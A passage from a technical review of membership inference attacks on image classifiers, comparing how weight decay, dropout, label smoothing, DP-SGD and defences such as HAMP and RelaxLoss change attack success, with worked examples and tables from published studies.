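In the differential privacy rows, DP-SGD gave near-complete protection from these attacks, but it lowered test accuracy by 26 points on Purchase100 and 28 points on CIFAR-10, and roughly tripled and doubled the training time, respectively. On Purchase100, weight decay at λ = 0.005 brought the attack's advantage within 0.01 of its value under DP-SGD, with a model 15 points more accurate. But weight decay offers no guarantee against a better attack. The guarantees for the DP-SGD models were loose. If δ is ignored, an ε_DP of 2.38 limits the advantage of any attack on the outputs to 0.83, and an ε_DP of 4.95 limits it to 0.99. The measured advantages were far below these limits.

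Khalil and colleagues also tried altering the outputs after training, by mixing each example's logits with those at the centre of its predicted class. On the CIFAR-10 model with weight decay and dropout at 0.25, this halved the attack's advantage from 0.154 to 0.077 without changing the accuracy. They use only average measures of attack success and leave the true positive rate at low false positive rates to future work. They attribute the remaining vulnerability after regularisation to outliers, which a stronger attack can single out.

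### Eight methods and two attacks that disagree

Kaya and colleagues compared eight methods on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: weight decay, unit dropout, spatial dropout, label smoothing, early stopping, Gaussian noise added to the training images, random cropping and distillation. Random cropping pads each image and cuts out a random part at every step. Distillation here means training on another network's outputs, softened by a temperature $T$.

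The networks were plain convolutional networks with four to nine layers, trained for 30 epochs, and were weaker than today's models. Without defenses, they had test accuracies of 92.6% on Fashion-MNIST, 81.9% on CIFAR-10 and 57.3% on CIFAR-100.

The first attack was Yeom and colleagues' loss threshold. The second was a classifier trained directly on the target's outputs. It receives the whole output vector but not the correct label, which weakens it when the target makes many mistakes on new data. On the undefended networks, the threshold attack was stronger, with an advantage of 0.69 on CIFAR-100 compared with 0.50 for the classifier.

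For each method, Kaya and colleagues picked three strengths. One gave the highest test accuracy. The other two weakened the threshold attack as much as possible while lowering accuracy by at most 5% or 15% relative to the undefended network's. The next table shows the results for the 5% limit, with their relative changes converted into advantages so that the two attacks can be compared.

| Dataset | Method and strength | Relative change in accuracy | Threshold attack | Attack classifier |
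|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| | Weight decay, λ = 0.0005 | +1.0% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| | Unit dropout, r = 0.5 | −3.4% | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| | Spatial dropout, r = 0.25 | −0.6% | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| | Label smoothing, ε = 0.01 | +1.2% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | Random cropping | −3.7% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| | Distillation, T = 25 | −2.4% | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Undefended | | 0.69 | 0.50 |
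| | Weight decay, λ = 0.0005 | −2.4% | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| | Unit dropout, r = 0.25 | −1.4% | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| | Spatial dropout, r = 0.25 | −2.0% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| | Label smoothing, ε = 0.95 | +5.6% | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| | Random cropping | −4.4% | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| | Distillation, T = 50 | −4.2% | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Spatial dropout and random cropping weakened both attacks on both datasets. Unit dropout also weakened them, but much less, and on CIFAR-100 it hardly affected the threshold attack.

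Weight decay and label smoothing weakened the threshold attack but strengthened the classifier attack. On CIFAR-10, weight decay at λ = 0.0005 lowered the threshold attack's advantage by 17% and raised the classifier attack's by 36%. The contrast was greatest for label smoothing on CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.5, the strength that gave the best accuracy. Test accuracy rose by 5.9%, while the threshold attack's advantage fell by 32% and the classifier attack's rose by 59%. A developer who ran only the threshold attack would have concluded that smoothing improved both accuracy and privacy.

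An attacker can use whichever attack works better, so the larger of the two advantages is the fairer summary. Weight decay on CIFAR-10 still helped a little, because the best attack's advantage fell from 0.36 to 0.30. The classifier's advantage rose, but only closer to that of the stronger attack. Smoothing with ε = 0.5 on CIFAR-100 did harm, since the best attack had an advantage of 0.69 on the undefended network and the classifier reached 0.79 on the smoothed one. Any attack's advantage is a lower limit on the output gap, so smoothing left a gap of at least 0.79. On Fashion-MNIST, smoothing with ε = 0.01 also raised the best attack's advantage, from about 0.10 to 0.11.

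The threshold attack also succeeded in some cases where the classifier failed. On CIFAR-100, distillation reduced the classifier to guessing but left the threshold attack with an advantage of 0.22. On CIFAR-10, extreme label smoothing (ε = 0.99) reduced the classifier's advantage to zero, while the threshold attack kept 0.19. At this setting the target is 0.109 for the correct class and 0.099 for each of the others, so the outputs carry little information for a classifier that does not know the label. The threshold attack does use the label. If Kaya and colleagues had run only the classifier, this setting would have looked like a complete defence. They also use a white-box metric that finds differences between training and test images even where both attacks fail.

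They tuned the 5% and 15% settings against the threshold attack only, so the classifier's column shows how well a defence tuned against one attack works against another. Weight decay and label smoothing carried over badly on the harder datasets.

Kaya and colleagues then combined methods on CIFAR-100. Random cropping alone cut the threshold attack's advantage by 80% and accuracy by 4.4%.

| Addition to random cropping | Cut in threshold advantage | Loss of accuracy |
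|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 4.4% |
| Weight decay | 85% | 5.8% |
| Unit dropout | 85% | 10.3% |
| Label smoothing | 87% | 10.5% |
| Spatial dropout | 96% | 31.4% |
| Stronger cropping instead | 87% | 5.9% |

Of the additions, only spatial dropout did better than more aggressive cropping alone, and it reduced accuracy by almost a third. Pairing distillation with weight decay reduced accuracy by nearly half. In Khalil and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, by contrast, adding dropout to weight decay improved both accuracy and protection. Their network started without strong augmentation and had more room to improve.

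On Fashion-MNIST, Kaya and colleagues also compared regularisation with DP-SGD. With a very weak privacy guarantee (ε_DP of about 3,000), DP-SGD cut the threshold attack's advantage by 82% and accuracy by 4.1%. Unit dropout at a rate of 0.95 cut the advantage by 85% and accuracy by 2.5%. DP-SGD with a far stronger guarantee (ε_DP of about 0.15) cut the advantage by 93% and accuracy by 16.7%. Against these two attacks, other methods could match DP-SGD's protection with less loss of accuracy. However, DP-SGD is meant to limit even attacks nobody has yet tried, which this comparison does not test.

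### Settings tuned for accuracy

Developers normally choose weight decay, dropout and label smoothing strengths for test accuracy, so any privacy gain is a side effect. In Kaya and colleagues' experiments, the strengths that gave the best accuracy cut the threshold attack's advantage by an average of 40% on Fashion-MNIST, 22% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, where the attack was strongest. Random cropping was the main exception. On CIFAR-10, its most accurate setting raised accuracy by 3.5% and nearly halved the threshold attack's advantage.

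The evidence is clearest for weight decay, because many developers use the same conventional value of λ. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes an attack based on mathematical conditions that link a trained network's weights to its training examples. On CIFAR-10, the attack's AUC was 81% whether the network was trained with λ = 0.0001 or without weight decay. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, it identified 2.76% of members with weight decay and 2.93% without.

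Jebreel and colleagues' comparison of weight decay and dropout is the most informative recent one because it used LiRA instead of a threshold attack. They trained a small Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 in 22 configurations and measured the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where random guessing would also score 0.1%. They set the cut-off on the target model's own scores, which favours the attacker. Their baseline used random crops, horizontal flips and Cutout, which blanks out a square patch of each image, with weight decay of λ = 0.0005 and no dropout. Each row of the table except the last two changes only the setting named.

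| Setting | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, λ = 0.0005 | 93.76% | 26.1 | 5.93% |
| λ = 0.00005 | 92.56% | 17.6 | 4.77% |
| λ = 0.005 | 92.21% | 2.10 | 1.39% |
| λ = 0.01 | 89.25% | 1.38 | 0.54% |
| λ = 0.05 | 18.92% | 1.00 | 0.10% |
| Dropout, r = 0.1 | 92.83% | 5.06 | 3.21% |
| Dropout, r = 0.25 | 92.16% | 3.07 | 2.24% |
| Dropout, r = 0.5 | 89.97% | 1.75 | 1.01% |
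| Rotation, colour changes and CutMix in place of Cutout | 93.69% | 1.59 | 1.87% |
| The same, with λ = 0.001 and r = 0.1 | 93.18% | 1.42 | 1.21% |

Membership leakage was highest at λ = 0.0005, the value that also gave the best accuracy. Reducing λ tenfold lowered accuracy by 1.2 points but also lowered LiRA's true positive rate, so in this range less weight decay gave more privacy, the reverse of the usual trade-off. Above 0.0005, more weight decay gave more privacy. At λ = 0.005, LiRA identified less than a quarter as many members as at 0.0005, and accuracy was about 1.6 points lower.

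At similar accuracy, weight decay protected this network better than dropout did. Weight decay at 0.005 and dropout at 0.25 both gave about 92.2% accuracy, but LiRA identified 1.39% of members with weight decay and 2.24% with dropout. At around 89% to 90% accuracy, it identified 0.54% with weight decay and 1.01% with dropout. This ordering may not hold in other setups. The λ of 0.005 that worked well here ruined Khalil and colleagues' DenseNet on the same dataset, and the effect of a given λ depends on the optimiser, learning rate and architecture.

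Data augmentation gave more protection than either. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the rectangle's area. Combined with rotation and colour changes, it cut the true positive rate by more than two thirds and kept almost all the accuracy. Adding a little dropout and stronger weight decay lowered that rate to 1.21%. Li and colleagues tested augmentations individually and found that noise, Cutout and colour changes had little effect on attack success. The two results are compatible, since Jebreel and colleagues also found that rotation alone did little, and got their large reductions by combining several augmentations.

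### Strong settings and underfitting

A method strong enough to stop the attacks often also stops the model from learning. In the most extreme case in the LiRA experiments of Jebreel and colleagues, λ = 0.05 reduced LiRA to exactly the guessing rate by producing a model with about 19% accuracy on a ten-class task. The loss ratio was 1.00, which on its own would look like perfect generalisation. Jebreel and colleagues warn that a very low loss ratio can indicate underfitting and should be read alongside accuracy and test loss.

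The milder settings also work by making the model fit its members less well. Raising λ from 0.0005 to 0.005 raised the mean loss on members from 0.008 to 0.111, a factor of 14, and the mean loss on new images from 0.206 to 0.233. The gap between the two groups shrank only because the model got worse on members. Accuracy fell little, because the model still classifies a member correctly when its confidence in the right class drops from 0.999 to 0.9. When regularization is strong enough, the model begins to misclassify members, and its accuracy on new data falls too. Khalil and colleagues' Purchase100 network reached that point between λ = 0.001 and 0.005, where training accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 77.8%.

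*Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) also concludes that L2 regularisation strong enough to defend a model is generally impractical. In its experiments, where the attacker has no data from one of the target model's classes, successively stronger regularisation lowered test accuracy from 76% to 65% and then 55%.

Fine-tuning is a partial exception because dropout on LoRA's added matrices leaves the pretrained model intact. *LoRA-Leak* tests both dropout and differential privacy on the same language model. On the news articles, DP-SGD with an ε_DP of 10 lowered the best attack's AUC to 53.9%, against 55.3% for dropout at a rate of 0.99. But its error on held-out text was 1.223, against 1.108 for dropout, and it made training take 31 times as long. On the medical questions, the gap in AUC was wider (52.7% against 60.2%), and DP-SGD again had a much higher error (1.090 against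 0.970). Fine-tuning without the two layer types that leaked most lowered the AUC about as much as dropout at 0.95, but the model did moderately worse on the medical questions.

### Label smoothing in other comparisons

He and colleagues also found more leakage under label smoothing, as two other studies did. They compared smoothing with several defences on six datasets and recorded the best attack in each case. The best attack did better against smoothed models than against undefended ones on almost every dataset. On CIFAR-100 its accuracy rose from 97.6% to 98.8%, so it made half as many mistakes. The models were badly overfitted, and the smoothing was far stronger than usual.

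Li and colleagues also found that smoothing raised the accuracy of a simple attack on all their datasets. But they saw inconsistent behaviour across datasets and warn against general claims about whether such training methods help or hurt. Kaya and colleagues' results support some caution, since on Fashion-MNIST smoothing with ε = 0.9 weakened both attacks, by 64% and 100%, and lowered the model's accuracy by 1.5%. The evidence that smoothing helps attacks is strongest for moderate smoothing on harder tasks, where smoothing most improves the model's accuracy and developers are most likely to use it.

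Label smoothing appeared to reduce memorisation in one test, unlike in the attacks. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image an extra label drawn at random, from 10,000 possible labels on CIFAR-100, and trained one additional layer to predict it from the network's final features. This layer did not influence the rest of the network, so it could succeed only if the features already identified individual images. Weight decay, dropout and label smoothing all reduced its accuracy. They did so again for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% of the labels deliberately wrong, where strong weight decay drove the accuracy on both the random and the wrong labels close to zero.

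By this measure smoothing reduces memorisation, yet it often makes members easier to identify. Both can be true because predicting a random label requires features that tell one member from another, while a membership attack needs only a difference between members and non-members as groups. Smoothing produces tight clusters, which remove the features that tell members apart but can preserve the difference between the two groups.

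Results with Becker and colleagues' own regulariser, which penalises the network whenever the extra layer succeeds, show that random-label recovery and membership inference are only loosely connected. In one check, a newly trained layer recovered about 15% of the random labels from a network trained with this penalty, against about 70% without it. They also attacked the ImageNet model with a classifier that takes its sorted logits as input. At the penalty strength that gave the best test accuracy, the attack's accuracy fell only from 64.3% to 62.3%.

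## Why label smoothing can make training examples easier to identify

A membership attack needs a difference between members and non-members as groups, and label smoothing can create one. Smoothed training pulls every member's output towards one target, with a true-class confidence of 0.91 for 10 classes and ε = 0.1. A non-member's output comes close to that target only if the network generalizes to it. On tasks where the network often fails to generalize, members' outputs cluster in a narrow band while non-members' outputs spread out. An attacker can use this band to identify members, even though their confidence is lower than it would be after one-hot training.

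### Average confidence can hide the difference

Suppose a developer trains one network on one-hot labels and another on smoothed labels, and tests each on 100 members and 100 non-members. The true-class confidences are as follows.

| Network | Group | At the top confidence | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | Members | 95 at 1.00 | 5 at 0.60 |
| One-hot | Non-members | 60 at 1.00 | 40 at 0.40 |
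| Smoothed | Members | 95 at 0.91 | 5 at 0.60 |
| Smoothed | Non-members | 35 at 0.91 | 65 at 0.70 |

The one-hot network's mean confidence is 0.98 on members and 0.76 on non-members, a difference of 0.22. The smoothed network's means are 0.89 and 0.77, a difference of 0.12. A developer who looked only at these averages would conclude that smoothing nearly halved the leak.

An attacker who labels every example at the top confidence a member would get the opposite result. This rule correctly identifies 95 members on either network, but it mislabels 60 non-members on the one-hot network and 35 on the smoothed one, so the advantage rises from 0.35 to 0.60. On either network, the attacker can gain another 0.05 by also labeling the examples with a confidence of 0.60 as members, because only members have that confidence. Label smoothing therefore raises the largest possible advantage from 0.40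 to 0.65.

Smoothing raised the network's confidence on the 40 hardest non-members from 0.40 to 0.70, which brought the average confidences of members and non-members closer together. It also lowered 25 other non-members from the top confidence to 0.70, so the attacker no longer labels them as members. The developer would not notice the problem from the accuracy gap either, because the smoothed network classifies all 200 examples correctly.

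### Why a threshold at the mean training loss can miss the band

Yeom and colleagues' attacker labels an example a member if its loss is below the model's mean training loss. This works well after one-hot training because most members have a loss near 0 and a few have much higher losses, which pull the mean above almost all the others. In the invented one-hot network, the 95 confidently predicted members have a loss of 0 and the other five have a loss of 0.51, so the mean is about 0.026. The attacker correctly labels the 95 as members but also mislabels 60 non-members, for an advantage of 0.35.

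Smoothing can remove that skew. Suppose that all 100 members of a smoothed network have losses spread evenly between 0.08 and 0.11 (confidences of about 0.90 to 0.92). Half of them lie above the mean of 0.095. If 35 non-members are spread across the same range and the other 65 have higher losses, an attacker who uses the mean as the cut-off catches 50 members and wrongly flags 17 or 18 non-members. The advantage is about 0.33, slightly lower than on the one-hot network. Moving the cut-off to 0.11 would catch every member and wrongly flag 35 non-members, for an advantage of 0.65.

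This is one possible reason why, in the experiments of Kaya and colleagues, the threshold attack weakened under smoothing while the attack classifier became stronger. It applies only if few members have unusually low confidence. If five of the 100 members had a confidence of 0.60, the mean loss would rise to about 0.116, above the whole band, and the attacker would again identify the other 95.

The attack also depends on which labels are used to compute the loss. Suppose an attacker used the mean loss from a training log as the cut-off. That mean is computed against the smoothed labels and is at least 0.50 here, so the attack would classify every example with a confidence above about 0.61 as a member, including all 100 non-members of the smoothed network in the table. It would fail because of the badly chosen cut-off, even though the output gap would be as wide as before.

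### Even probabilities on the wrong classes

Label smoothing gives the model a target probability for each wrong class as well as for the true class. For example, a photograph of a cat may look a little like a dog. If the photograph is a member, training lowers the dog probability and raises those of the other wrong classes until they are all about 0.01. If it is a non-member, the model still gives dog a higher probability than the other wrong classes. An attacker can therefore sometimes distinguish a member from a non-member even when both have the same true-class confidence.

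| Score | Member | Non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.91, then nine classes at 0.01 | 0.91, then one class at 0.05 and eight at 0.005 |
| True-class loss | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Maximum confidence | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Entropy | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Second-largest probability | 0.01 | 0.05 |

An attacker cannot separate these two examples by loss or maximum confidence. Entropy separates them, but the member has the higher entropy, so an attacker who assumes that low entropy indicates membership would get the pair wrong. A classifier trained on the three largest probabilities can learn the actual pattern.

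Kaya and colleagues suggested this as the cause of their results, supposing that smoothed networks overfit the smooth labels and so give smoother outputs on training images than on test images. An attack classifier that takes the output vector as input can use that difference, while a loss threshold cannot. Kaya and Dumitras (2021), in *When Does Data Augmentation Help With Membership Inference Attacks?*, tested seven training methods on three image classification tasks and found that label smoothing consistently increased the risk of membership inference. He et al. summarise their explanation in the same terms, saying that smoothing makes the probabilities of the wrong classes more uniform on members than on non-members.

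The benchmark by He and colleagues supports this account. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing strengthened the best attack, even though it pushed the model's confidence on members towards only 0.2 and slightly narrowed the accuracy gap, from 67.5 to 66.3 points. Of the six defences they rated, label smoothing was the only one that reduced protection.

They also compared how well two properties of a network predict attack success on CIFAR-10. The first was the accuracy gap, and the second was the Jensen–Shannon distance between the entropy distributions of members and non-members, a symmetric measure of how far apart the two distributions are. An attack classifier's success had a correlation of 0.99 with this distance and 0.76 with the accuracy gap. In one network the accuracy gap settled at around 30 points after 40 epochs, but the attack kept improving as the entropy distributions moved apart.

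### Dog breeds and a ResNet-50

The clearest measurements of smoothing's effect on confidence come from Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021), in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*. They took a ResNet-50 network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on 8,232 photographs from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. They trained a shadow model in the same way, with the same smoothing, on 8,232 other photographs and used it to set up three attacks, based respectively on maximum confidence, entropy and the three largest probabilities. The table compares the ordinary network with four modified versions.

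| Network | Test accuracy | Calibration error | AUC, maximum confidence | AUC, entropy | AUC, three largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 59.7% | 25.1% | 78.1% | 78.2% | 78.3% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 64.7% | 5.8% | 85.6% | 85.4% | 86.2% |
| Laplace approximation | 59.6% | 5.6% | 78.2% | 78.0% | 78.4% |
| Temperature scaling, T = 10 | 59.7% | 51.0% | 69.8% | 60.8% | 79.6% |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.001 | 48.2% | 11.9% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 61.9% |

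Smoothing made the network five points more accurate and narrowed the accuracy gap from 38.8 to 35.0 points, but every attack became stronger. Almost all of the change came from the attacks mistaking fewer non-members for members. The maximum-confidence attack identified 84.0% of members on the one-hot network and 81.8% on the smoothed one, but its false positive rate fell from 39.0% to 24.0%, so its advantage rose from 0.45 to 0.58.

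The confidence figures show the same thing. With 120 classes and ε = 0.1, the smoothed target for the correct class is 0.901. The non-members that the three-probability attack wrongly classified as members had a mean top confidence of 0.909, close to that target. Those it correctly classified as non-members had a mean of 0.48, down from 0.75 on the one-hot network. Weighted by group size, the mean for all non-members was about 0.85 after one-hot training and 0.59 after smoothing.

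Hintersdorf and colleagues also computed the earth mover's distance, the average amount by which one group's scores would have to shift to match the other's. Smoothing doubled this distance between the top confidences of members and non-members. Comparing averages would therefore probably have revealed the problem too, unlike in the invented example, where smoothing brought the averages closer together.

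The second network, a ResNet-18 trained on 12,500 CIFAR-10 images, used a smoothing factor of only about 0.008, which puts the target at about 0.99. The AUC of the maximum-confidence attack still rose from 77.5% with one-hot labels to 87.1%, and test accuracy rose from 69.4% to 71.9%. With one-hot labels, the non-members that the attack misclassified as members had an average confidence that rounded to 1.0000, indistinguishable from that of a well-fitted member. The slightly lower target changed this enough to cut the attack's false positive rate from 44.8% to 24.0%.

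Weight decay protected the dog network best, mainly because the network no longer fitted its data well. It classified only 74% of its own training photographs correctly, compared with 98% without the extra weight decay, and its test accuracy fell by 11.5 percentage points.

Temperature scaling appeared to help against the two single-score attacks, but the AUC of the attack on the three largest probabilities rose slightly. Dividing the logits by 10 after training flattens every output, so the maximum confidence depends heavily on the 119 other logits. This does not remove the information about membership, because an attacker with the full output can undo the division.

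The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the networks were badly overfitted and Hintersdorf and his co-authors trained each one only once. The direction agrees with results on data other than images. *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) compares its own defence, which is based on less confident predictions, with label smoothing at the smoothing factor that gave the best accuracy. Smoothing raised the attack's true positive rate on the Texas100 hospital records from 3.87% to 5.61%.

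### What LiRA finds

The experiments above measure attacks that apply the same rule to every example, mostly with averages such as AUC. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with LiRA. They chose the smoothing factor by test accuracy, which gave 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 0.3 on CIFAR-100. For each training method, they trained 128 networks, each on a random half of the data, and attacked 10 of them using the others as shadow models. Except where noted in the table, they randomly cropped and flipped the training images.

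| Dataset | Test accuracy, one-hot | Test accuracy, smoothed | TPR at 0.1% FPR, one-hot | TPR at 0.1% FPR, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 92.9% | 8.20% | 5.22% |
| CIFAR-10, no cropping or flipping | 82.9% | 83.7% | 20.35% | 14.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.3% | 72.2% | 34.17% | 39.21% |
| CIFAR-100, no cropping or flipping | 54.0% | 53.7% | 54.26% | 69.71% |
| SVHN | 92.6% | 93.7% | 5.27% | 7.89% |

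Smoothing made LiRA more effective on CIFAR-100 and SVHN but less effective on CIFAR-10. The reduction on CIFAR-10 was even larger at a false positive rate of 0.001%, where LiRA identified 2.45% of members without smoothing and 0.14% with it. Li and colleagues conclude that smoothing does not consistently increase leakage, which contradicts Kaya and Dumitras's finding.

The score that LiRA uses, $\ln(p_y/(1-p_y))$, may explain the CIFAR-10 result. After one-hot training, a network might give an example a confidence of 0.9999 if it was trained on that example and 0.99 if it was not, which correspond to scores of 9.2 and 4.6. With 10 classes and ε = 0.2, smoothed training holds members near a confidence of 0.82, a score of about 1.5. A CIFAR-10 network classifies most non-members correctly, and many of them probably end up near the same score, which would leave an attacker few extreme scores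 to support a confident accusation. On CIFAR-100 the network misclassifies more than a quarter of non-members, so training on an example still changes its score a lot. This explanation does not fit SVHN, where the networks are as accurate as on CIFAR-10. The SVHN result is also the least certain, since LiRA's success varied by about 1.6 points between networks and smoothing changed it by 2.6 points.

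The lower LiRA figure on CIFAR-10 does not prove that the output gap narrowed, because LiRA's score uses only the true-class confidence and ignores how evenly the network spreads the remaining probability. The maximum-confidence attack became more accurate on average against the same smoothed networks. Smoothing on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to have made members slightly easier to identify as a group, while protecting the few that LiRA could identify almost with certainty.

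Attacks that use a single cut-off rarely find that minority. On CIFAR-100 networks trained without smoothing, Li and colleagues found that the maximum-confidence attack was right about 75.6% of the time but caught only 0.08% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, slightly fewer than guessing would catch. LiRA caught 25.7%. The AUC figures for the dog network therefore measure a change in average risk and give little idea of how many people an attacker could confidently identify.

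### Very heavy smoothing

Extreme smoothing factors can weaken attacks by making the target nearly uniform across classes. They weakened Kaya and colleagues' attack classifier on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. The number of classes helps explain the difference. With 10 classes and ε = 0.99, the correct class's target is only 1.1 times as large as each of the others. With 100 classes and ε = 0.95, it is still about six times as large, so the model's outputs on members remain distinctive.

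On CIFAR-10, the protection lowered the network's accuracy by 10% in relative terms and did not remove all of the difference between training and test images. Kaya and his co-authors also measured how much they had to alter an image before the network's loss on it fell below the median loss for training images. In the undefended network, training images needed changes about 55% smaller than test images did. At ε = 0.99, the changes were still 37% smaller, although the attack classifier could no longer tell the two groups apart.

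### Whether overconfidence protects or exposes

Hintersdorf and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is a natural defence, and that reducing it makes training data easier to identify. *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* treats overconfidence as the source of the leak and protects members by making predictions less confident. Evidence supports both positions because they concern different examples. The advantage of an attack that uses a confidence cut-off rises with the model's confidence on members and falls with its confidence on non-members.

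The invented one-hot network gives the top confidence to 95 members and 60 non-members, so guessing that every example in that group is a member has an advantage of 0.35. If a developer lowered the network's confidence on 25 of those non-members and changed nothing else, the advantage would rise to 0.60. Lowering its confidence on 25 of the members instead would cut the advantage to 0.10. Either change would make the network less confident on average.

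The evidence for protection comes from non-members that attacks misclassify as members. The maximum-confidence attack on the ResNet-18 trained with one-hot labels misclassified 33% of photographs from STL-10, a dataset with similar subjects, and 52% of synthetic images that imitated CIFAR-10. Hintersdorf and colleagues also proved that, for networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives the maximum confidence towards 1. When they multiplied the pixel values of test images by 255, the attack classified 99.8% of them as members. They argue that a court should not accept such an attack as proof that a developer trained on stolen data.

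Scaled images do little to protect a real person, however, because an attacker who holds someone's medical record has no reason to multiply its values by 255. False accusations against ordinary non-members matter more, and they make a single confidence cut-off unreliable. They hinder LiRA less, because it accounts for an easy photograph receiving high confidence whether or not it was in the training set. On CIFAR-100, LiRA scored 25.7% and the maximum-confidence attack 0.08% against networks with this kind of overconfidence.

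Methods that stop a network from becoming nearly certain about its training examples tend to weaken membership inference attacks. Jebreel and Sánchez found that LiRA lost much of its advantage on networks that were well regularised without losing accuracy. Label smoothing also lowers the network's confidence on members, but in the dog network it lowered confidence on non-members much further.

Developers usually measure overconfidence on test data, so a better calibration score describes only non-members. Hintersdorf and colleagues interpret their results as a general trade-off between calibration and privacy, but one of their own comparisons counts against this. The Laplace approximation reduces overconfidence by accounting for uncertainty in the weights of the finished network's final layer. On the dog photographs, it cut the calibration error to 5.6%, about as far as smoothing did, and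 left the AUC of all three attacks almost unchanged. On CIFAR-10, it cut the error from 24.0% to 8.7% and slightly lowered the AUC. Since it does not retrain the network, it never pulls members towards a common target. Calibration can therefore improve without extra leakage, and the extra leakage under smoothing seems to come from how smoothing changes training.

### Model inversion is a different attack

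*Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) found that label smoothing also helps model inversion, which shares the abbreviation MIA with membership inference. In model inversion, an attacker tries to reconstruct what a class looks like, such as the face of a person whom a network can recognise. In a toy example with three classes of points on a plane, a smoothed network was highly confident only near its training points, so an attacker who searched for high confidence ended up closer to them. On face-recognition networks trained on CelebA photographs of 1,000 people, smoothing with a factor of 0.1 raised the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier matched to the right person from 81.8% to 92.9%. It also raised the network's accuracy from 87.1% to 95.1%. A negative factor of −0.05, which sets the correct class's target above 1 and the others below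 0, cut the attack's success to 26.4% and the network's accuracy to 83.6%. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) adds that ordinary smoothing increases leakage when training data are scarce, and *Rank Matters* (2024) found that negative smoothing obstructs the attack less when the network was first trained on another set of faces. These experiments measure how well an attacker can reconstruct a class, so they do not show that negative smoothing would hide whether a particular photograph was in the training set.

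## Training targets designed to hide membership

Label smoothing lowers members' confidence, but it gives every member the same target, and non-members' outputs often differ from that target. A target that hides membership must give members the same spread of outputs as non-members. In the earlier thought experiment, where every member had a confidence of 0.8 and non-members had 0.6 or 1.0, matching the average confidence protected nobody. Training half of the members towards 0.6 and half towards 1.0 would make the two groups' outputs identical.

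Which members got which target would still matter. If an easy member got 0.6, the scores of members and non-members would match as groups, but an attacker using LiRA, who knows what score to expect for each example, could see that this one was far too low. So the safest target for a member is the output the model would give if it hadn't trained on that member. A developer can't get that output from the finished model, so practical defences use substitutes that take less computation.

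### HAMP: flatter labels and replaced scores

In *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, Chen and Pattabiraman propose HAMP, a defence that changes both training and the answers to queries:

1. It replaces each one-hot label with a soft label that puts probability $p$ on the correct class and shares the rest equally among the others. The developer chooses a threshold $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the label's entropy must be at least $\gamma \ln K$ for $K$ classes. With 100 classes, $\gamma = 0.1$ gives $p = 0.94$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ gives $p = 0.20$.
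2. It adds a weak confidence penalty, which rewards outputs with high entropy, to the training loss.
3. At query time, it also runs the model on a random input, such as an image of pure noise. It returns the scores for that input, rearranged so that the classes keep their original ranking. If the real output is (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) and the random input gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the user receives (0.5, 0.2, 0.3).

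The training half of HAMP amounts to heavy label smoothing with a light confidence penalty. For Purchase100, Chen and Pattabiraman set $\gamma$ to 0.8, which gives the correct class a probability of about 0.34. Ordinary smoothing would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.67 to produce that label, but accuracy was highest at $\varepsilon = 0.03$.

Training with these labels is meant to lower the model's confidence on members and raise the entropy of its predictions for them. The query-time step keeps only the ranking of the classes from the original scores. Unlike temperature scaling, this step cannot be reversed, because the returned numbers come from a different input. It also prevents honest users from telling a confident prediction from a doubtful one. An attacker can still use the ranking to check whether a prediction is right, and so can exploit any remaining accuracy gap between members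 and non-members.

The next table shows what each part contributed on Purchase100, with the strongest of several attacks in each case.

| Parts of HAMP in use | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.85% | 14.37% |
| Flatter labels | 81.75% | 4.76% |
| Entropy term | 81.10% | 3.39% |
| Replaced scores | 80.85% | 8.51% |
| Flatter labels and entropy term | 81.15% | 1.86% |
| All three | 81.15% | 0.40% |

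Across five datasets, the full defence lowered the attackers' average true positive rate from 13.48% to 0.8% and reduced model accuracy by 0.46 points. The attackers knew about the defence and trained their shadow models with it.

The HAMP paper compares HAMP with label smoothing on three datasets. HAMP's labels had 4 to 50 times the entropy of the smoothed labels. Attacks on models trained with label smoothing had an average true positive rate of 5.1%, about seven times the rate on HAMP models. That average includes Texas100, where label smoothing did worse than no defence.

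The sevenfold difference makes the labels look more important than they were. On Purchase100, the rate for smoothed models works out to roughly 6%, less than half the undefended rate, and HAMP's flatter labels alone gave 4.76%. Most of HAMP's advantage over smoothing on this dataset therefore came from the entropy term and the replaced scores.

### RelaxLoss: a floor under the training loss

*RelaxLoss* (Chen, Yu and Fritz, 2022) stops the training loss from falling to zero. The developer picks a target loss, such as 0.5, that the model could also achieve on new data. Training compares the mean loss of each batch of examples with the target. If the loss is above the target, training takes an ordinary gradient descent step. If it is below, the step depends on the epoch. In even-numbered epochs, training moves the weights in the opposite direction, which raises the loss.

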